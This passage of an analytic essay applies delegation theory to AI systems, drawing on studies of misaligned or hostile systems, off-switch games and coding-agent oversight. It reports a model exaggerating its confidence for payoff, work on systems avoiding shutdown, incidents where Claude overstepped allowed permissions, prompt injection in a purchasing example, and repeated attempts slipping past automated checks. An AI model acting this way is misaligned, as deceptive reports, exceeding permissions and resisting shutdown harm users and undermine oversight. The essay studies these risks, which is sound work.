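The intermediate choice is worthwhile here because need is fairly evenly balanced. If only 30 per cent of patients needed treatment, a hostile system could never get the larger group treated. Each additional patient in the smaller group would then add as much to the possible harm as to the possible benefit. A principal who cares only about the average outcome would show the system everything useful if it were probably not hostile, and nothing otherwise. A principal who refuses to risk mistreating more than, for example, 10 per cent of patients would still prefer a small group.

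She can do better if she knows something about how revealing an attribute can be. Suppose again that 30 per cent of patients need treatment, and that she can find an attribute that may prove a patient needs it but leaves everyone else with at least a 16 per cent chance of needing it. A hostile system that directs treatment to the wrong patients will then still help some of them. If the system is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, she gains about 0.027 per patient under Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, instead of nothing. If she chooses the attribute well, she can gain from the system as long as the chance of hostility is below 71 per cent.

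These payoffs assume that the facts are as favourable as possible when the system is friendly and as unfavourable as possible when it is hostile. Even a friendly system cannot use an attribute unrelated to the illness to help her, so 0.4 is the most she can gain. The model also covers only one decision, so she cannot learn from the results. Fudenberg and Liang describe work by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which the principal tests the system without revealing whether a task is real. If she can run enough tests and the system's memory is imperfect, she does as well as she would if misalignment were not a problem.

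### Trusting a system with every decision

Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work, but *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) allows any degree of alignment. In its model, whether the principal should delegate depends on the system's accuracy (how well its beliefs fit the facts), its alignment (how close its aims are to the principal's) and its reach (which decisions and options it has access to). The principal may be uncertain about all three.

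They prove that a principal who would trust the system with every possible decision must agree with it almost completely. Suppose she learned exactly what the system believes and values, and then preferred one act to another while the system preferred the reverse. There would then be a choice between two acts, differing only in the circumstances where the system has those beliefs and values, in which she would do worse by delegating than by choosing herself. A principal who would delegate every choice must therefore rank acts as the system does once she knows its beliefs and values.

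Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one example, the principal thinks that the chance of rain is 50 per cent. The system shares her aims but is far too cautious: it puts the chance at 60 per cent when rain is certain and at 40 per cent when there will be none. Someone offers her a bet that pays 1 if it rains. If the bet costs 0.5, the system accepts exactly when it will rain, which earns her 0.25 on average. If it costs 0.9, the system always refuses, as she would have done alone. Delegation is never worse than her own judgement, whatever the price. However, she would object to a refusal at 0.9 if she knew that the system's estimate was 60 per cent, because that estimate means rain is certain.

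But Herrmann and colleagues compare delegation only with the principal acting on her own information. If she could ask the system for its estimate, she would infer from an answer of "60 per cent" that rain was certain, and would accept every bet priced below 1. At a price of 0.9, this would earn her 0.05 on average, while delegation earns nothing. So delegation can be rational in their sense without being better than asking for advice.

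A second example sets accuracy against alignment. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and the principal can open it and take the contents or leave it and get 0. On her own she opens it and expects 2. The system learns one value that the box does not contain. If it shared her aims, it would leave the box closed after ruling out 8, and she would expect 2.33. But the system also gains 4 or loses 3 whenever it opens a box, with equal probability, and she does not know which. Her expected payoff from delegating is then 1.92, so she should open the box herself. (The paper adds up the system's correct decisions wrongly, but its conclusion is right.)

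A system's access to better options can matter more to the principal than how closely its aims match hers. Suppose the principal can come across three kinds of box, each equally likely, and earns 0.67 on average by opening only those worth opening. A system with the same beliefs and aims can also come across two better kinds, and earns 1.90 on average over all five. She would gain from delegating even if the system kept a fee, as long as the fee was less than 1.23. But wider access can also hurt her if it exposes the system to decisions with much worse options.

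Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error when to delegate. They add that this method becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

### A system that wants to be relied on

A user often has to decide for each task whether to rely on an AI system, and may ask the system how likely it is to succeed. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study a system that earns a fee for each task the user gives it, whether or not it succeeds.

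In a numerical version of the model, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. Doing it herself takes effort worth 0.5 and always succeeds. Delegating it costs a fee of 0.1, and the system succeeds on 85 per cent of easy tasks and 15 per cent of hard ones. She would do best to delegate the easy tasks, which gives her 0.75 on average, and do the hard ones herself, but only the system knows which tasks are easy.

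If a system always claims high confidence, its reports are useless. When the user knows that 80 per cent of tasks are easy, her best option without honest reports is to delegate everything, which gives her an average of 0.61 per task, compared with 0.70 with honest reports. When only 20 per cent are easy, her best option is to do everything herself, which gives her 0.50, compared with 0.55 with honest reports.

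The game has two rounds, and the user does not know whether the system is honest or strategic, or how often it will face easy tasks. Arghal and colleagues prove that concern for its reputation does not keep a strategic system honest. If strategic systems always told the truth, the user would blame every failure on bad luck, so a false claim would not damage the system's reputation.

How much a strategic system exaggerates its confidence depends on how much it values the second round. Suppose a user delegates only after a confident report, and would do so even if every strategic system exaggerated. A system that puts more than half the weight on the current fee then claims high confidence on every hard task. A more patient system does so on only some hard tasks, if a failure would make her stop trusting it. It may also understate its confidence on an easy task, but only if she thinks most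 systems are strategic and so treats a low report as a better sign than a high one.

Arghal and colleagues then used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the system and gave it its true chance of success on each task. In about 4,000 trials, it reported high confidence on 98 per cent of easy tasks and 56 per cent of hard ones. In states where the theory predicts that it will always exaggerate, it exaggerated on 72 per cent of hard tasks. It seems to have underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

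The AI system also answered real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. Its confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were correct inside the game.

They calculate that, with the exaggeration measured in the first experiment, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of what she could gain from an honest system. About 71 per cent of that loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, so she could not recover it by being more sceptical. Similarly, in the standard model, a principal who corrects perfectly for a known bias still loses the information that the agent's coarse messages leave out.

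The experiment is weaker evidence about what AI systems do unprompted. Arghal and colleagues told the model that it was strategic, that its reports need not be true and that it should maximise its payoff. These instructions created the conflict of interest that the theory assumes. The researchers tested only one model, and the user was a mathematical rule instead of a person.

### When a human works with the system

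In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study a principal who can let either a human or an AI system make a decision, where the system's choices suit her better. If the system decides, the human has less reason to find out which option is best. They find that a principal who needs the human's effort is more likely to let him decide and to invest less in the system's reliability. She may even prefer a somewhat biased system.

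Aghion and Tirole's model can be applied to a system that takes over the principal's search. Suppose that the system finds her favourite project 60 per cent of the time at no cost. The human agent's favourite suits her with probability 0.9, hers suits him with probability 0.5, and learning about the projects with probability e costs him e². If the system has authority, he learns 20 per cent of the time and she gets 0.672. If he has authority and falls back on the system's suggestion, he learns 35 per cent of the time and she gets 0.705. If the system is 95 per cent reliable, she should give it the authority, since his effort no longer matters much and she gets 0.951 instead of 0.937.

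*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) also makes the human the biased party. An algorithm produces a prediction that everyone can see, and the principal either acts on it or passes the case to a human with private information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, an algorithm scores reports of child maltreatment. The agency automatically investigates those with very high scores, and a social worker decides whether to investigate the others.

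Xu shows that a better-informed human can make delegation worse. Suppose the agency gains 7 from investigating a genuine case and loses 3 from investigating an unfounded one. It would then investigate whenever the risk is above 30 per cent. The social worker has the same values, but he also loses 2 in effort on each investigation, so he investigates only when the risk is above 50 per cent. According to the score, the risk in one case is 60 per cent.

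| What the social worker knows | His estimate of the risk | Agency's payoff if he decides |
|---|---|---|
| Only the score | 60% | 3.0 |
| A little more | 40% or 80%, equally likely | 2.5 |
| Much more | 20% or 100%, equally likely | 3.5 |

With a little more information, he drops the cases he puts at 40 per cent, which the agency would have investigated. With much more, he drops only cases that the agency would also drop. An agency that can act on the score alone gets 3.0 without him, so it never loses when he learns more, but an agency that must always leave the decision to a human can lose. Xu applies this to the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Xu models this requirement as an obligation to delegate every case to a human, which is a strict reading, since a human can oversee a system without making every decision.

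A more accurate algorithm can also hurt the agency. Suppose that 30 per cent of reports are genuine and that the social worker's own impression is right 80 per cent of the time. Without an algorithm, he investigates whenever his impression is bad, and the agency gets 1.26 per report. Suppose an algorithm then divides the reports into two equal halves, with risks of 15 and 45 per cent. In the low-risk half, a bad impression raises his estimate of the risk only to 41 per cent, so he investigates none of them. The agency's payoff falls to 1.10, because it would have wanted him to investigate the reports that gave him a bad impression. It could avoid this loss by designing the algorithm so that no score falls below 20 per cent.

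Xu suggests that such conflicts may explain why people who work with accurate algorithms often make disappointing decisions. The model shows that this is possible, but people may also ignore or misread predictions even when preferences don't conflict.

### A system that can be switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) in effect models a veto. An AI system can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, a human can let it go ahead or switch it off. The system's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, which she knows but it is uncertain about. In the veto models of Dessein and Mylovanov, by contrast, the party with the veto lacks information.

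Suppose the system thinks its plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2. If it waits, she stops the plan whenever it is bad, and the expected value is 6. The system therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. If it were certain of her preferences, it would learn nothing from her choice and gain nothing by waiting.

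The result depends on the probability ε that she makes the wrong choice. Waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, so the system prefers to wait only if ε is below 0.4. This threshold falls as the system becomes more confident. If it were 95 per cent sure that the plan was good, it would wait only if ε were below 0.05.

Later work weakened the conclusion further. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a system may ignore a shutdown command if its designers made a mistake in specifying what humans might want, because the command then no longer gives it the information it needs. Garber and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that a system with information the human lacks may avoid being switched off even if it shares her aims and she is perfectly rational.

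A small change to the example shows why. Suppose that only the system knows whether the plan is good, and that she thinks the chance is 40 per cent. If she learned nothing from the system's waiting, she would stop every plan. The system serves her better by carrying out good plans without asking, which is worth 4 on average. This illustrates the usual argument for delegation, that authority lets the informed party use what it knows. If the system could tell her what it knew and she believed it, it would not need to bypass her.

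### A small, known bias in these models

Most of the conflicts above are large or uncertain, but the same examples can also include a small, known bias. Suppose that the informed party shares the principal's payoff but also gains or loses a little whenever it takes a particular action or gets the principal to take it. The next table shows how large this extra payoff can be, in each example's own units, before it changes any decision.

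| Example | Source of the bias | Harmless if below |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Liang: attribute that identifies need exactly | System gains from each treatment | 5 |
| Herrmann and colleagues: box with −5, 3 or 8 | System gains from opening | 1 |
| Arghal and colleagues: hard tasks | System gains from each task it gets | 0.45 |
| Xu: social worker who knows a little more | Each investigation costs him effort | 1 |
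| Off-switch game: plan worth 10 or −10 | System gains from acting | 10 |

A small bias is harmless in these examples because each has only two options, and the options are never nearly tied. Advice can then do as well as delegation, as with the loan officer who recommends accepting or rejecting a mortgage. These models therefore neither confirm nor contradict Dessein's result, which depends on a decision that can take many values. An AI system that sets a budget and has a known bias of 0.01 still falls under the standard model, where the principal loses 0.0001 under full delegation and 0.0033 under advice.

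Even a 1 per cent chance that the system is hostile raises the principal's expected loss under full delegation from 0.0001 to 0.0059. If a hostile system may choose any budget between 0 and 1, it picks whichever end of the range is further from the right budget, and her expected loss is 0.583.

She can protect herself by restricting the system's options instead of what it sees. Suppose the system is hostile with probability 0.1 and otherwise unbiased. Her expected loss is 0.083 if she decides alone and 0.058 if she delegates fully. If she allows only budgets between about 0.24 and 0.76, the loss falls to 0.036. The range should narrow around 1/2 as hostility becomes more likely, shrinking to that single point when the probability of hostility reaches one half, the same limit as in the treatment example. The standard model's cap at 1 − b would help little here, because a hostile system could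 still choose a budget that is far too low.

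## Which of the theory's assumptions hold for AI systems

The argument for delegating to a slightly biased agent has five main premises: he knows more than the principal, his preferences differ from hers by a small and known amount, she can limit his options, she can commit to delegating, and her losses are bounded. Research from 2025 and 2026 makes it possible to check each premise for AI systems. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where programmers use AI coding systems that edit files and run commands. Anthropic estimates in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions its Claude models take through its public interface.

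### Who knows more

An AI coding system usually has more information than its user about the code it has just written. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such systems. Of these, 59 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

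But the user usually knows more about what the work is for. Anthropic classified 500,000 cases in which people interrupted its coding system, Claude Code, and the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. When the system stopped by itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent.

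The user and the AI system each have private information, as the two parties do in Harris and Raviv's model, so when the system's bias is very small, the decision should go to whichever of them has the more important information. This favours letting the system fix a bug, since most of the relevant information is in the code, while the user keeps the decision about what the product should do.

The standard model also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41 per cent of developers said they often found that a system had reported a task as finished when parts were missing or broken. Asking for advice is better than delegating if the user can detect such errors, because she sees them before they take effect. Errors she cannot detect hurt her equally in both cases.

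### Whether the bias is small and known

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested how far four language models' recommendations change with the circumstances. Park gave the models 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can halt production, which fits the values that AI companies train into their models, or continue and monitor, which is cheaper. Park collected 50 answers to each dilemma in neutral wording and 50 under each of three kinds of commercial pressure.

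| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured the cautious option | Share of these cases that pressure reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training on values | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama, after training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 2% |

After training, the models' preferences were fairly stable. Whether they were close to the user's depends on the user. A company that would halt production anyway agrees with the system, but a company with good reasons to continue may find that explaining them doesn't change the recommendation. One kind of pressure was the news that the company would probably go bankrupt without immediate savings. If that news should change the decision, an adviser whose answer stays the same is of little use.

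The size of the disagreement also depended on the subject. Pressure reversed GPT's recommendation in 78 per cent of cases about the welfare of third parties, but in none about physical safety or honesty. A single number b cannot describe preferences that vary by subject, and a user can discover them only by testing. Park used small models that are no longer the latest, so the figures may differ for current models.

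Another company's instructions can change the bias further. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, had five models choose work schedules on a person's behalf, with a score displayed for each schedule. When told to serve the person faithfully, the models chose the highest-scoring schedule in every run. When the instructions added a conflicting objective, Claude still mostly chose that schedule, while GLM mostly deviated downwards from it, GPT-mini mostly upwards, and Qwen in both directions. A user who doesn't know what instructions a system has received may not know which way it is biased. This uncertainty can make advice better than full delegation, as it can with a manager of unknown ambition.

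A small, known bias favours delegation only if the agent adjusts its advice to offset the correction. A manager who expects head office to subtract £50 from his request adds another £50. If an AI system always recommends £50 too much, however its advice is used, the user can subtract £50 and get exact advice, whereas she would overspend by £50 every time if she delegated.

It is unclear how often AI systems behave like the manager. Arghal and colleagues' model exaggerated its confidence, but they had told it to maximise its own payoff. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases from groups of AI systems in which one system with private information distorted its reports to improve its own payoff. Neither study shows that an ordinary assistant inflates its advice because it expects the user to discount it.

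### Approval without review

A user whose approval is required for every action has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but she has real authority only if she knows enough to tell which actions to refuse.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the system's requests to take an individual action. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

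An automated check blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. Adding the testers would have raised that to only 89.6 per cent, because they stopped just six commands that the check would have allowed. These results come from a company that was making the check its default. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. But Wu and colleagues also found that 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code.

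Knowing about the risks did not make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with coding systems, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used the systems.

Users seem to exercise real authority over larger choices. According to Anthropic, they rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, possibly because a plan concerns the purpose of the work, which users understand better than they do a single command.

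In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent works harder when the principal is overloaded. An AI system probably works just as hard either way, so an overloaded user may gain nothing except time.

### Limits that have to hold

A delegation set restricts an agent only if he cannot choose anything outside it. A purchasing system told to spend no more than £900 might still spend more, but a payment card with a £900 limit would prevent that.

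Anthropic describes internal incidents in which its automated check stopped Claude. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The theory assumes that the agent wants a slightly different decision from the principal, but in these cases Claude seems to have pursued the user's goal by means the user had not allowed.

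In Huang and colleagues' simulations, AI systems acting as sellers could drift into keeping prices high together, and warnings against this often failed unless the rules of the environment enforced them. A technical limit is safer than an instruction. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one developer removed his coding system's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he did not want.

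Withholding a permission is more reliable than using an automated check, because the check has to recognise each dangerous action. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check works better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. If each of three attempts had an independent 11 per cent chance of passing, at least one would pass about 30 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts at the same action are probably not independent, so the true figure may be lower.

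Users also remove limits themselves. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

### Keeping the power to interrupt

Users of AI systems rarely commit to not intervening. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code work without approving its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to supervise the system as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding tool that gives the system more freedom as the user's approvals accumulate, and lets her withdraw any particular freedom later.

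The power to overrule makes delegation equivalent to advice only if the agent inflates his choices because he expects to be overruled. If an AI system does not do this, the user can keep the power without losing anything. She then does not need to commit to accepting the system's choices, but she also no longer has the main reason to prefer delegation to advice. The remaining reason is that delegation saves her time, which the standard model leaves out.

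Being able to interrupt an AI system helps only if the person delegating to it notices a problem in time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent of developers watched the system's output and intervened when needed, but only 20 per cent kept or checked a log of its actions.

### How bad the worst outcome can be

In the standard model, a slightly biased agent cannot do much damage, because he always chooses a decision close to the right one. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of its models' actions through the public interface appeared irreversible, though it relied on Claude to classify them. At that rate, a business whose system takes 10,000 actions a month would still have about 80 irreversible ones.

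A few of these may be very harmful. In another of the incidents inside Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and to delete other jobs, which would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors. When a single action can do this much harm, the probability of that action may matter more than the system's average accuracy. The user can reduce the possible loss by withholding permissions, keeping backups or delaying actions until she can reverse them.

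The theory also counts only the losses of the principal and the agent. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied harm to someone else. They had 597 people each report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reports to a machine by giving it explicit rules, choosing its training data or setting it a general goal.

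The preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that people asked for more cheating when they could do so through training data or a general goal than when they had to tell the machine what to do. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, says in its announcement of the article that machines were often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A perfectly obedient system has no bias from the user's point of view, but it lacks the scruples that might lead a human agent to refuse.

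### Where people draw the line

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work. They used three language models to sort 1,535 written answers by the most authority the developer would give the AI, and researchers who checked a sample largely agreed with the results. In 74 per cent of the answers, the developer would at most let the system produce work that needed sign-off before it took effect. In 10 per cent, it could act unless the developer stopped it, and in 16 per cent it could act with minimal human involvement.

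Developers typically let a system only make suggestions on design, planning, mentoring and communication. They were more willing to let it carry out testing and other checks. This broadly fits the theory if human judgement and context matter more in the first group of tasks. But personal reasons also mattered. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let a system produce the work, and those who identified more strongly with a task were less willing to let it make the decision. Developers were more willing to hand over decisions about demanding tasks.

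Wu and colleagues examined how much autonomy people gave their systems. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation, while differences between types of work explained only 2.1 per cent. If people followed the theory closely, the type of work would probably matter more, since it affects both what information the system has and how much harm it can do.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) reports that several open-source software projects forbid AI systems from acting autonomously but welcome their help. The maintainers of these projects have to review whatever outsiders submit.

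Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested how people's choices change when an adviser gains authority. The 121 participants first read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option.

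When choosing whom to ask, participants picked the third adviser most often, in 40 per cent of cases. In later tasks, where an adviser might also draft a message or act for them, they picked it less often and more often chose the adviser that matched them in both respects. A person who makes the decision herself risks little by hearing a recommendation she disagrees with, because she can ignore it.

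Participants could also refuse all three advisers in the later tasks. They did so in 12 per cent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message and 38 per cent when it would act. The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, so differences between tasks cannot explain the rise from 12 to 38 per cent. However, the choices were hypothetical and do not show whether people refused because they feared bad decisions or because they wanted to keep control.

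### The arguments for autonomy and for advice

The best argument for wider autonomy is that requiring constant approval protects users less than it seems to. Technical limits and automated checks may stop more dangerous actions than constant approval does, and let people focus on reviewing plans and results. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, though the people who chose this mode may already have been more productive.

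The case for letting an AI system only advise is strongest when the user cannot tell which way it is biased, when limits on it may fail, or when mistakes are irreversible. Advice also loses less information than the theory predicts if the system does not adjust its recommendations to account for how the user corrects for its bias. But the user needs enough time and knowledge to judge the advice, or the system will in effect make the decision. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

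Many developers want something between asking an AI system for advice and delegating the decision to it. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for systems whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

### A purchasing assistant

Suppose an office manager orders supplies using an AI assistant provided by an online marketplace. The right amount to spend on an order is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000, and the assistant always leans towards spending £50 too much. An error of £50 costs the office £2.50, and doubling the error quadruples the cost. In one order in 1,000, hidden instructions on a seller's page direct the assistant to make a fraudulent purchase of £20,000. If the manager places the orders herself, the fraud can cost her at most £1,000.

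The next table gives the average cost per order, excluding the manager's time. When the manager has to approve each purchase, she lets ordinary orders through and catches 13.6 per cent of the fraudulent ones, the same percentage of dangerous commands that the testers caught.

| Arrangement | Cost of ordinary errors | Cost of fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, and the assistant does not adjust to her corrections | £0.00 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
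| Advice, and the assistant adjusts to them | £15.93 | £1.00 | £16.93 |
| Enforced spending cap of £950 | £2.33 | £0.95 | £3.28 |
| Approval of each purchase | £2.50 | £17.28 | £19.78 |
| Full autonomy | £2.50 | £20.00 | £22.50 |

If the assistant adjusts to her corrections and there is no fraud, full autonomy is much better than advice, as Dessein's result implies. But losses are not small and bounded here, and advice becomes better once fraud affects more than about one order in 1,400. If the assistant does not adjust to her corrections, advice is better even without fraud, unless the time she spends placing an order is worth more than £2.50.

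The cap is better than full autonomy because it limits the largest loss, but only if it can be enforced. If it failed in one fraud in ten, the total cost would rise from £3.28 to £5.19. Whether she knows the exact bias matters less. If the assistant were actually biased towards spending £200 too much, ordinary errors would cost £32.71 under the £950 cap and £29.33 under the best cap, so most of the additional cost would come from the larger bias rather than the choice of cap.

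Approving each purchase is better than the cap only if the manager has real authority. Even if reviewing orders took no time, she would have to catch about 96 per cent of the fraudulent ones to do as well as the cap does. She might manage this, because a £20,000 order for office supplies is easier to spot than a dangerous command, but the cap does not depend on her attention. She could also combine the two by letting the assistant place small orders freely and requiring her approval only for the few above a lower limit.

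Advice that she can correct costs £2.28 less per order than the cap, but the cap is better if the time she spends placing an order herself is worth more than £2.28.
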